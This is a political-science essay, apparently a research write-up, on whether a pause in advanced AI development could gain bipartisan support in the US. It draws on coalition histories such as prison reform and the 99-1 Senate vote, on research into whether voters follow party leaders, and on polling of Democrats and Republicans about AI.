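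*Stakeholders*, the groups involved in the debate, matter too. In Colorado's insurance fight, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups faced 10 insurance associations and their allies. The contest was familiar, and legislators knew which side they were on. A year later, six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Industry can also support regulation, as when the bail industry helped write Idaho's law because the tools threatened its business.

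The remaining trigger is the *policy subsystem*, the network of committees, agencies and lobbies that deals with a subject such as insurance or policing. A new issue can inherit the party conflicts of whichever subsystem takes it up. Since AI touches many subjects, its regulators can look for a friendlier subsystem, which the study calls *subsystem shopping*. For example, supporters of Colorado's facial recognition bill avoided a fight purely about crime by combining policing with schools.

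It is hard to tell how much each trigger matters. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and definition of the problem, so comparing them can't show which difference won over Republicans. The study also covers only bills that passed, so if partisanship blocked other AI bills, it would miss the cases where the triggers did the most damage.

### What the triggers mean for a pause

Colorado's 2022 law is the closest of these cases to a pause, and it got Republican votes. But it limited what public bodies could buy, and companies could keep developing facial recognition. The law's main corporate opponent had little lobbying experience, and an association of police chiefs supported a halt to new purchases. AI developers now have a $125 million super PAC network and would be defending their main business against a pause.

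The definition of the problem is the most promising part for advocates, because losing control of AI is a new danger that neither party has spent decades arguing about. The parties have argued for decades about racial bias, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a bipartisan draft AI bill in 2026 left out discrimination because the subject had become "anathema" to Republicans. Even the phrase "AI safety" may be a poor choice. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* reported that by mid-2024 Elon Musk and others on the right were using it to mean removing "woke" limits on what chatbots could say.

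The biggest obstacle is the pause itself, which is about as strict as regulation gets. Under the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Cross-party bills are milder. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want companies to build in a "kill switch". In December, Moran and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety. One of the Democrats, George Whitesides, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Legislators building cross-party support for AI safety are doing so partly by rejecting a ban.

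Republican legislators in the survey gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, which might help keep AI risk out of party conflict now that leaders of several AI companies have called for a slower pace. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies could slow themselves down, and other Trump allies suspect them of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Academics may be more useful, since legislators from both parties were willing to hear them on specific questions about AI's risks.

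The choice of subsystem is still open. If a pause goes to the committees and lobbies that fight over business regulation, Colorado's insurance vote is a bad sign. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who has called for a pause, compares AI to nuclear power and wants a joint congressional committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. This approach would treat AI as a dangerous national technology, and Republicans are used to strong government control of those. It would also invite Trump's argument about staying ahead of China.

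### Whether AI can stay out of party conflict

All this advice assumes that advocates can influence whether AI becomes partisan. Many people think they have very little influence, because politicians will use an issue against each other once it matters to enough voters, whatever campaigners say. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls a left-right split almost inevitable, even though its author wants to prevent one. Casar, a member of Congress, told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* that Democrats had a "huge opportunity" to stand with ordinary people and leave Republicans on the side of "scumbags like David Sacks and Elon Musk".

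Voters show signs of a split too. In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Jacobson and colleagues also think the opportunity for cross-party laws has shrunk since 2022, as AI lobbying has become better organized and legislators have moved from general concern to stricter proposals.

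The objection is probably right about the long run, but advocates can still affect how sharply the parties split. If Republicans held 48 Senate seats and a fifth of them backed a bill, it would get nine or ten Republican votes, which could be enough to end a filibuster. If the issue became a test of party loyalty, the bill might get none. Recruiting a few Republican sponsors early could therefore matter a great deal, even if most of the party ended up opposed.

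Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected public concern to rise regardless and thought there would be a short window for legislation after the midterms. He expected it to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would start using AI to stand out in their primaries and would rather campaign on the issue than compromise. Leicht also expected Trump to sign a bill that both parties supported, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance, a likely candidate. Basu was less hopeful that Trump would sign.

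Any law from that period would be a compromise, and nothing in Leicht's account suggests that it would include a pause. Some advocates would accept a testing law anyway and hope to strengthen it later. Illinois illustrates the risk of that plan. Its 2019 law had support from both parties, but two years later Republicans opposed a requirement to report data. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such agreement is often a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

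## The case for a left-right coalition across parties

Moderates in both parties already work together on AI, but nothing they have proposed comes close to a pause. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, members of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a centrist group in the House, wrote to Trump as he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. They asked for common standards, testing and incident reporting.

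A transpartisan coalition joins the left and right flanks of the parties, and neither flank has to adopt the other's reasons or move toward the center. Supporters of a pause like the idea because people who feel strongly about a demand are less likely to weaken it. In ordinary bipartisanship, legislators near the middle trade concessions until both sides can accept the text, and a halt to AI development would be an obvious thing to trade away.

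The political scientist Steven Teles, with Heather Hurlburt and Mark Schmitt, set out the strategy in *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2014. They argued that experts and moderates could no longer make an idea respectable to both parties. Each side now had its own gatekeepers, people with "unquestioned ideological credibility" who decided what a loyal conservative or liberal could support. An advocate would need a gatekeeper on each side to vouch for the measure in that side's own terms. A Republican senator worried about a primary challenge gets more protection from a famous conservative's endorsement than from a professor's.

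### How conservatives changed their minds about prison

Prison reform was their main example. Republicans had campaigned for decades on long sentences, yet by 2014 conservatives in many states were helping to shorten them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran a campaign called Right on Crime, which argued that conservatives should distrust prisons as much as any other government program. Newt Gingrich and Ed Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, endorsed it. Conservative reformers talked about spending and public employee unions, while liberals gave other reasons. The conservatives also did little to coordinate publicly with reformers on the left, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which helped pay for Right on Crime, kept a low profile.

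David Dagan and Teles told the longer story in *Prison Break* (2016). They doubted that the high cost of prisons, a common explanation for the change, was enough to turn conservatives against them, because earlier budget crises had not done so. Cost did matter in Texas, where legislators in 2007 put about $240 million into treatment and other alternatives instead of paying much more for new prisons. Crime had also fallen a long way, which made it less useful as a campaign issue. In their account, a small group of conservatives used this opening to win over others. One was Pat Nolan, an unmistakably conservative former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had served time for corruption and afterwards worked for a Christian prison ministry.

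In December 2018, Congress passed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal drug sentences and let prisoners earn earlier release by completing rehabilitation programs. The Senate voted 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36, and Trump signed it.

The details are less encouraging for a pause. A similar sentencing bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2015 with support from both parties, but Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, never gave it a floor vote. The 2018 bill got one after Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, helped persuade Trump to endorse it. Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, supported both bills. Even so, eight years passed between the launch of Right on Crime and the signing. The law also covered only federal prisoners, who were fewer than a tenth of the people behind bars. Supporters of a pause may not have eight years, and a limit that covered only a tenth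 of the leading AI developers would do little to pause development.

A similar effort on climate failed. Richard Cizik, vice president of the National Association of Evangelicals, tried to get evangelical leaders to support action on global warming. Conservative activists forced him out and funded a campaign that presented environmentalism as an attack on religion and the free market. Teles, Hurlburt and Schmitt thought Cizik's backers had misjudged the Republican Party. In their view, his association had little influence in evangelical politics, and he was asking evangelicals to fight a powerful part of their own coalition that would do whatever it took to defeat climate legislation.

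An AI pause looks more like the climate case than the prison case, because no defender of long prison sentences had as much money as the AI companies and their investors. A conservative who vouched for a pause would need enough standing to survive their opposition.

### The 99-1 vote

The best-known left-right victory on AI policy came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that White House advisers also supported it. The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Steve Bannon, a White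 House strategist in Trump's first term whose podcast is popular with Trump's supporters, had also attacked it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the amendment's two main sponsors, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. The other main sponsor, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted states to stay free to act on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. She called an earlier compromise "another giveaway to tech companies", as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported.

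The vote count makes the fight look more one-sided than it was. The day before the vote, Blackburn had reached a deal with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. By that evening she was sponsoring the amendment to remove it, and the Senate voted at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz voted to remove the ban too, once it was clear he had lost.

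The senators who voted 99-1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws were not voting for an AI pause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result would allow work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. The vote also didn't settle what states may do. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again to override state laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote the following June was an attempt by moderates from both parties to revive a milder version of what the left-right coalition had defeated.

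### Sanders, Bannon and the signatures

Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders came much closer to backing a pause on 15 September 2026, when they spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders said that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down and wanted the president to act alone. The next day, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed a pause.

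Sanders and Bannon agreed that people need more control over AI and that the industry has too much power. But *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described their proposals as far apart. They differed most over China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Sanders was asking for a pause as this debate defines it, while Bannon wanted some kind of slowdown but did not say where development should stop.

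Their positions on China may be easier to combine than they look. Newsweek reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants both a pause and a ban on chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that controls on chip exports could slow China enough for democracies to slow down too. A conservative could accept that reasoning without trusting Beijing to keep a promise. But Xi would have less reason to sign a treaty with a country that was cutting off China's supply of chips, unless Washington offered to lift the controls in return.

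The event also broke one of the rules that had worked for Right on Crime, whose conservatives kept their distance from the left. Sharing a stage got far more press than two separate speeches would have, but it may have made Bannon less effective at vouching for a pause to Republicans, because any who heard about a pause at that event also heard Sanders call Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

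Bannon had already signed a stronger statement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. This is probably the clearest case of prominent people on the left and right backing the same halt, although it applies only at a very high level of capability. But they risked little by signing, because the statement had no measurable threshold or enforcement agency, and they were commentators and former officials with no vote in Congress. A politician could also oppose a pause while supporting everything in the institute's later Pro-Human AI Declaration, which, as Curi summarized it, calls for protecting human agency, avoiding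 concentrations of power and holding companies accountable.

### A caucus for the new Congress

Members of Congress have been more cautious. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Whitesides and Moran helped launch on 19 November 2026, is meant to promote bipartisan AI safety bills and brief members after serious incidents. Its founding statement, Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), lists 29 members, including the three co-chairs. Eight are Republicans, more than might be expected when the White House opposes regulation. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, cited a caucus figure that 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. If that is right, neither party has yet established itself as the one voters trust on the issue.

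The members agreed on "targeted guardrails", so joining didn't commit them to supporting a pause or rule one out. Both Obernolte and Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the September pause bill, are members. The group looks more like centrist bipartisanship with a few progressives than a left-right coalition, since none of its Republicans has anything like Bannon's following. Pause advocates could still use it to meet Republicans who take the danger seriously.

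### Data centers on the ballot

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats have gone further than their representatives in opposing data centers. Opponents won 40 of the 41 local contests in November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including four proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

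Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a post-election event that the places voting for limits showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans, as Mills reported. Because he was comparing places, his remark is weaker evidence than a survey of individual voters' parties and votes. The places were also not typical, because someone had to care enough to get a measure on the ballot, and Ohio alone had 21 of the 41. Nine of the measures were non-binding. Still, opponents of data centers had also won all six local votes earlier in the year, and their combined record of 46 wins out of 47 is hard to get with only one party's support.

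It is much less clear that these voters would support a pause. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that they cared about local control as well as noise, water use and electricity bills. A company could meet most of these objections by building its own power plant, using less water, or moving to another county, but none of those changes would satisfy someone who fears losing control of AI.

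Some of the opposition to data centers seems to go beyond the buildings. The pollster Brent Buchanan said at the same event that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that the centers also ran services like Netflix and GPS, some answered that those already worked fine, so "why do we need more data centers?" That is close to the thought behind a pause, that existing technology is good enough for now, though it isn't a fear of losing control of AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

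*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll. That is too many people for most of them to live near a proposed site, so noise and lost farmland don't explain their answer, though higher electricity bills might. A better test of their motives would be to ask opponents whether they would still object to a data center that cost them nothing and stood 200 miles away. Those who said yes would be the first people for a pause campaign to approach.

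Local opposition to data centers could help a pause even if few opponents care about AI risk. These fights give neighbors from both parties practice at working together, which the pause movement mostly lacks. Because companies train the most capable models in very large data centers, enough restrictions on building them would slow development. But a local ban tends to move a project instead of stopping it, and Mamo pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment. A group that has won its local vote also has little reason to keep campaigning.

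### What Congress passes with votes from both parties

Turning any of this into federal law would take votes from both parties, which is more common than the news suggests. *The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, examined what majority parties in Congress had tried to pass since the 1980s. It found that they had not become any better at passing their own programs, and that when they succeeded, they usually had the votes of most of the minority party in at least one chamber. In related work, Curry and Lee looked at the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016. The parties moved much further apart over that time, yet recent laws drew nearly as much support from both parties as laws in the 1970s had.

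This counts against Teles, Hurlburt and Schmitt's 2014 conclusion that openings for transpartisan coalitions were rare and becoming rarer, and that donors should almost always be ready to work mainly with one side. Their example was the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, which passed in 2010 without Republican votes after advocates had spent years looking for them. Curry and Lee's figures suggest that such laws are exceptions. Many of the laws they counted were minor, but they found substantial support from both parties for landmark laws too.

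Their findings strengthen the case for seeking Republican votes more than the case for a coalition of Sanders and Bannon. The successful bills usually had the support of at least one of the minority party's top leaders. Majorities won that support by dropping the proposals the minority disliked most or by giving it something it wanted. In this kind of centrist bargaining, a pause is the sort of proposal that gets dropped.

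### Stopping a law and writing one

A left-right coalition is much better placed to stop a bill than to pass one. Suppose 25 senators on the left and 16 on the right dislike the same bill for opposite reasons. Together they have 41 votes, enough to block most bills by keeping debate open, without having to discuss what they would do instead. To pass a bill of their own, they would need 19 more senators, a House majority and the president. The 99-1 vote was also easier to win than passing a bill, because removing a section from a budget bill took only a simple majority.

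A left-right coalition can get a measure through Congress and still lose to a veto. In 2019, Sanders and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, got a resolution through both chambers to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's override attempt got 53 votes, short of the two-thirds it needed.

The best recent counterexample is a law from November 2025 that ordered the government to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, forced a House vote with a discharge petition, which only four Republicans signed. The bill passed 427 to 1 after Trump dropped his opposition. So the two flanks can beat the leaders who control the House schedule. But the demand to release the files was simple, and voting against it was embarrassing. A pause bill has to specify which systems it covers,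 who measures them, what happens to violators, and what the United States does if China does not pause.

The coalition's members could no longer leave their reasons aside when drafting those provisions. Unions would want protection for jobs, and religious conservatives might care most about chatbots that imitate friends or lovers. Neither group has an obvious view on how capable a system must be before the limit applies. Many conservatives would also object to a new federal agency with power over private computing, while many progressives would object to an exemption for the military. Each of these disputes would give a member under pressure from party leaders or donors a respectable reason to leave.

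The people most committed to a pause also don't run the committees that would write it. Bannon holds no office. Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which can withhold votes but can't schedule hearings on a bill. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Sanders will be in line to chair the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, but a bill limiting AI companies would more naturally go to the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the senior Democrat there, wanted federal rules in 2025 that would help the United States stay ahead in AI. The new House caucus may give members outside the relevant committees some influence over the text, but it gives them no power to bring a bill to a vote.

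Massie, who is leaving Congress, has given up on this route. Newsweek reported that he told followers he didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", and that he wants a president and cabinet who will act instead. Bannon wants much the same. An executive order would bypass the committees, but it would require a president who wanted a pause.

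## Whether voters would follow their party leaders on AI

A president might win millions of Republican voters over to a pause by supporting it, or turn them away by campaigning against it. The campaigners are partly guessing how far voters follow their leaders. If Republicans would still think AI is moving too fast whatever Trump said, a Democratic campaign for a pause would risk much less than its critics fear. If they would adopt Trump's opinion, today's majorities could disappear soon after the issue became partisan.

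Political scientists have studied for decades whether voters follow their party leaders on other issues. They use the term *elite cue* for a party leader's signal to supporters about what position to take. They mostly agree that these cues change what people tell pollsters, but they disagree about how much and about whether the new opinions affect anything else.

### Why attentive partisans sort first

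The best-known account of how cues work is the receive-accept-sample model, from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. It has three steps:

1. *Receive.* People hear and understand some of the messages that politicians and the press put out. Those who follow politics closely take in many of them, and most others take in few.
2. *Accept.* People reject messages that conflict with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A Republican who has no idea that an argument comes from Democrats may well accept it.
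3. *Sample.* Most people don't have a finished opinion ready for a pollster. They think of a few things they have accepted, usually recent ones, and answer according to the balance.

Suppose Democratic leaders make ten arguments for a pause and Republican leaders make ten against it. A Republican who follows politics closely hears nine of each, accepts eight of the Republican arguments and only one of the Democratic ones, and will almost always tell a pollster that a pause is a bad idea. An inattentive Republican hears two of each, can't tell which party they came from, accepts one of each, and could give either answer. The same happens in reverse among Democrats, so attentive partisans disagree much more than inattentive ones. If leaders of both parties agreed, attentive people on both sides would hear the same message, have no partisan reason to reject it, and shift their opinions in the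 same direction.

Zaller (2012), *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, examined opinions on eight issues, including taxes, handguns and the Iraq war, in a 2008 survey of registered voters. As expected, opinions lined up with party most strongly among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter, 63 percent of people who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. A view on the war doesn't obviously imply a view on the climate, so people were probably taking both from the same leaders. According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, college-educated Democrats and Republicans also tend to be further apart than those with less education when party leaders openly disagree.

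Opposition from party leaders could hurt a pause in Congress before it showed up in national polls. Suppose 60 percent of Republicans favor a slowdown. The most attentive three in ten then hear their leaders attack it, and support in that group falls to 30 percent, while the rest don't hear the attacks and don't change their minds. Support among all Republicans drops only to 51 percent, so the press would still report a majority. But attentive people are more likely to vote in primaries. If they were the only ones who did, just 30 percent of a Republican senator's primary voters would want a slowdown.

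### Whether voters lead or follow

Voters may also agree with their party because they chose one that already shared their views. A single survey can't distinguish this from voters following their party. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, used panel surveys, which collect answers from the same people several times. If voters choose candidates based on an issue, those who agreed with a candidate before the issue became prominent should move toward that candidate afterwards. If voters follow, the candidate's existing supporters should adopt the candidate's position.

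Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalyzed four cases in which publicity had supposedly made an issue matter more to people's votes, and found little sign that it had. Instead, some people learned from the publicity where the parties or candidates stood, and often adopted their own side's position. His 2012 book, *Follow the Leader?*, found much the same in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections. One of its cases is relevant to how voters might respond to an AI accident. The Chernobyl disaster happened less than four weeks before the Dutch election of May 1986, but Lenz found little evidence that voters moved to parties that shared their view of nuclear power.

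In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz gave a simpler example from a 2012 survey. Among people who thought abortion should always be legal, 74 percent approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 percent of those who thought abortion should never be legal. Lenz thought only voters following their leaders could produce such a gap. But people with similar values might reach similar views on both subjects, so his conclusion seems too strong for one survey, and the panels are better evidence.

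Only about 60 percent of respondents in that survey knew that Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice than Mitt Romney and the Republicans, and the pattern appeared only among them. If 40 percent of Americans couldn't place the parties on abortion after decades of open conflict, many more probably can't place them on an AI pause, and so can't follow their party's position.

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested whether Republicans follow conservative ideas or a Republican leader. Trump suited the test because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In a January 2017 survey of about 1,300 people, the researchers told some respondents that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, and told a control group nothing about his position. Republicans who heard that Trump backed the liberal policy were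 roughly 15 points more likely to support it than Republicans in the control group. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who called themselves conservative were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

So were people who knew little about politics, which seems to contradict Zaller. The results differ because the experiment gave every respondent the cue, including people who ignore politics and had few other ideas with which to resist it. Outside a survey, many of them would never have heard what Trump thought. Opinion on a pause could therefore polarize in two stages, first among attentive people soon after leaders disagree, and then among everyone else if the dispute becomes impossible to miss, as it might in a presidential campaign.

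Barber and Pope's result supports Steve Bannon's plan to work through the president, because Republican voters who dislike regulation would probably accept a pause from Trump that they would reject from Bernie Sanders. It is also evidence against the idea that conservative worries about family, faith or human dignity would keep Republicans in favor of a slowdown if Trump campaigned against it.

Voters may adopt their party leaders' views on AI without voting on them. Reviewing Lenz's work, Zaller wrote that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Opinions they had picked up from leaders carried little weight when they chose candidates. A Republican who repeated Trump's case against a pause might not punish a Republican senator for supporting one. That would help a senator who feared ordinary voters, but not one who feared donors or activists.

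Zaller also thought his original book had neglected opinions that leaders can hardly change, such as hatred of taxes and fear of communism. Politicians tend to adapt to these opinions. John F. Kennedy acted on the belief that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to the communists, although polls at the time showed no such commitment. If fear of losing control of machines is as hard to change, Trump might have to move toward the voters. But a pollster can record that fear without learning whether it would survive a year of attacks from a trusted leader.

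### When arguments still work

People who follow their party can still listen to arguments. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments in which people learned both what a policy contained and where party leaders stood on it. The policy's content affected their attitudes at least as much as the leaders' positions did. But Bullock noted that people rarely know even a little about a policy. Voters may follow their leaders mostly because they lack other information.

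Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran a similar but larger experiment in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden took part in September 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). Before giving an opinion, each person saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported it.

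In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), the party leader's position influenced people, often more than the message did. But the message persuaded people by a similar amount whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) checked the analysis independently, and the results held up.

Arguments for a pause would therefore still raise support after Trump opposed it, but might not raise it enough to offset his opposition. Suppose an argument about losing control of AI raises Republican support for a pause by 4 points, and news of Trump's opposition lowers it by 6. If Trump already opposes a pause, the argument is still worth making, because without it support would fall by the full 6 points. But if a campaign provoked his opposition by making the argument, support would end up 2 points lower than where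 it began.

Persuading voters to disagree with their party leader would probably be harder in real politics than in the experiment. The researchers made sure that people read the opposing argument, and they presented the leader's position without the justifications that friendly media usually supply. Republicans who heard about a pause mainly from conservative television might hear their leader's position every night and almost never hear the argument against it.

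*Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues. Encouraging people to think harder did not measurably reduce it. People will judge a slogan such as "Stop the machines" by who is using it, but they may judge a pause more independently if campaigners explain which systems it would cover and that the chatbot on their phone would keep working.

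The choice of messenger also matters. *Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments with public health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsers often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarized anyone. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messengers on solar geoengineering, which, like AI, is a technology most people know little about. A messenger from the respondent's own party raised support by only about 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10 compared with one from the other party, though Trump was not one of the messengers.

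People also follow their party much less when they hear that lobbyists and campaign donors are behind its position, as Robison found in three survey experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*. Pause advocates can point to the super PACs that AI companies and investors have funded, though opponents could reply that Anthropic has funded the other side.

Values may also limit how far people follow their party leaders. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) surveyed the same Danes before and during a referendum campaign on joining a new European institution. People who learned their party's position adopted it when it fitted their existing view of the European Union. Americans have no decades-old attitude that bears on a pause as directly as Danes' views of the European Union bore on the referendum. A pause fits some conservative instincts, such as suspicion of Silicon Valley, and conflicts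 with others, such as suspicion of regulators, so Republican leaders could appeal to either.

None of these experiments tested a pause. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, did ask Americans about banning AI development. In one experiment, with 4,451 people in June 2024, they told some respondents that Democrats had used AI to deceive voters, others that Republicans had, and others nothing. Across their studies, they found that deceptive uses of AI raised support for stricter regulation, including a ban on AI development, but did not significantly lower opinions of the party responsible. So reports of misuse can make a ban more popular even when they name a party. But the experiment did not test whether voters follow their party's position on a ban, because it presented the parties as users of deceptive AI, not as supporters or opponents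 of the ban.

Such a test would be cheap. A pollster could describe a pause to several thousand Republicans, tell a third of them that Trump supports it, tell another third that he opposes it, and tell the rest nothing about his position. Half of each group could also read an argument about losing control of AI. Since Trump has opposed a slowdown, his support for a pause would have to be presented as hypothetical. The results would still help campaigners estimate how much support they lose because of his opposition and how much of it they could win back.

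### What Democrats and Republicans think about AI

Polls about AI measure at least three different things, which are worry about the technology, support for rules, and support for a pause. The gap between the parties varies a lot within each:

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
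| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| **Rules** | | | | |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Mandatory guardrails rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
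| **Pause** | | | | |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than guardrails | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 26% | 18% | 8 |

Pew's question is the most useful for tracking opinion over time because Pew has asked it repeatedly since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46 percent of Democrats.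 By June 2025, the share had fallen to 50 percent among Republicans and risen to 51 percent among Democrats.

The parties may have appeared to agree only because their opinions were passing each other as they changed. Axios reported in May 2026 that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The parties have also moved apart on some AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, but the gap for Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Trump administration, was only 1 point.

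Trump's enthusiasm for AI could explain why Republicans became less worried. It can't explain most of the Democratic trend, because Democratic concern had already risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president. ChatGPT's release between those years gave everyone more reason to worry.

The partisan gap on AI rules depends on whether a question brings the current government to mind. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". Only 7 percent of Republicans said "too much", compared with 9 percent of Democrats, so the gap may not reflect a dispute about regulation itself. Another 39 percent of Republicans said "about the right amount", and many of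 them seem to have been content with a government run by their own party. In January, Fox News found that 57 percent of MAGA supporters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of all voters. These gaps could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

Republican and Democratic voters look much more alike when a question describes a rule without asking about the government's record. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Sixty-six percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats supported a formal safety review of advanced models, while 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported government testing focused on national security.

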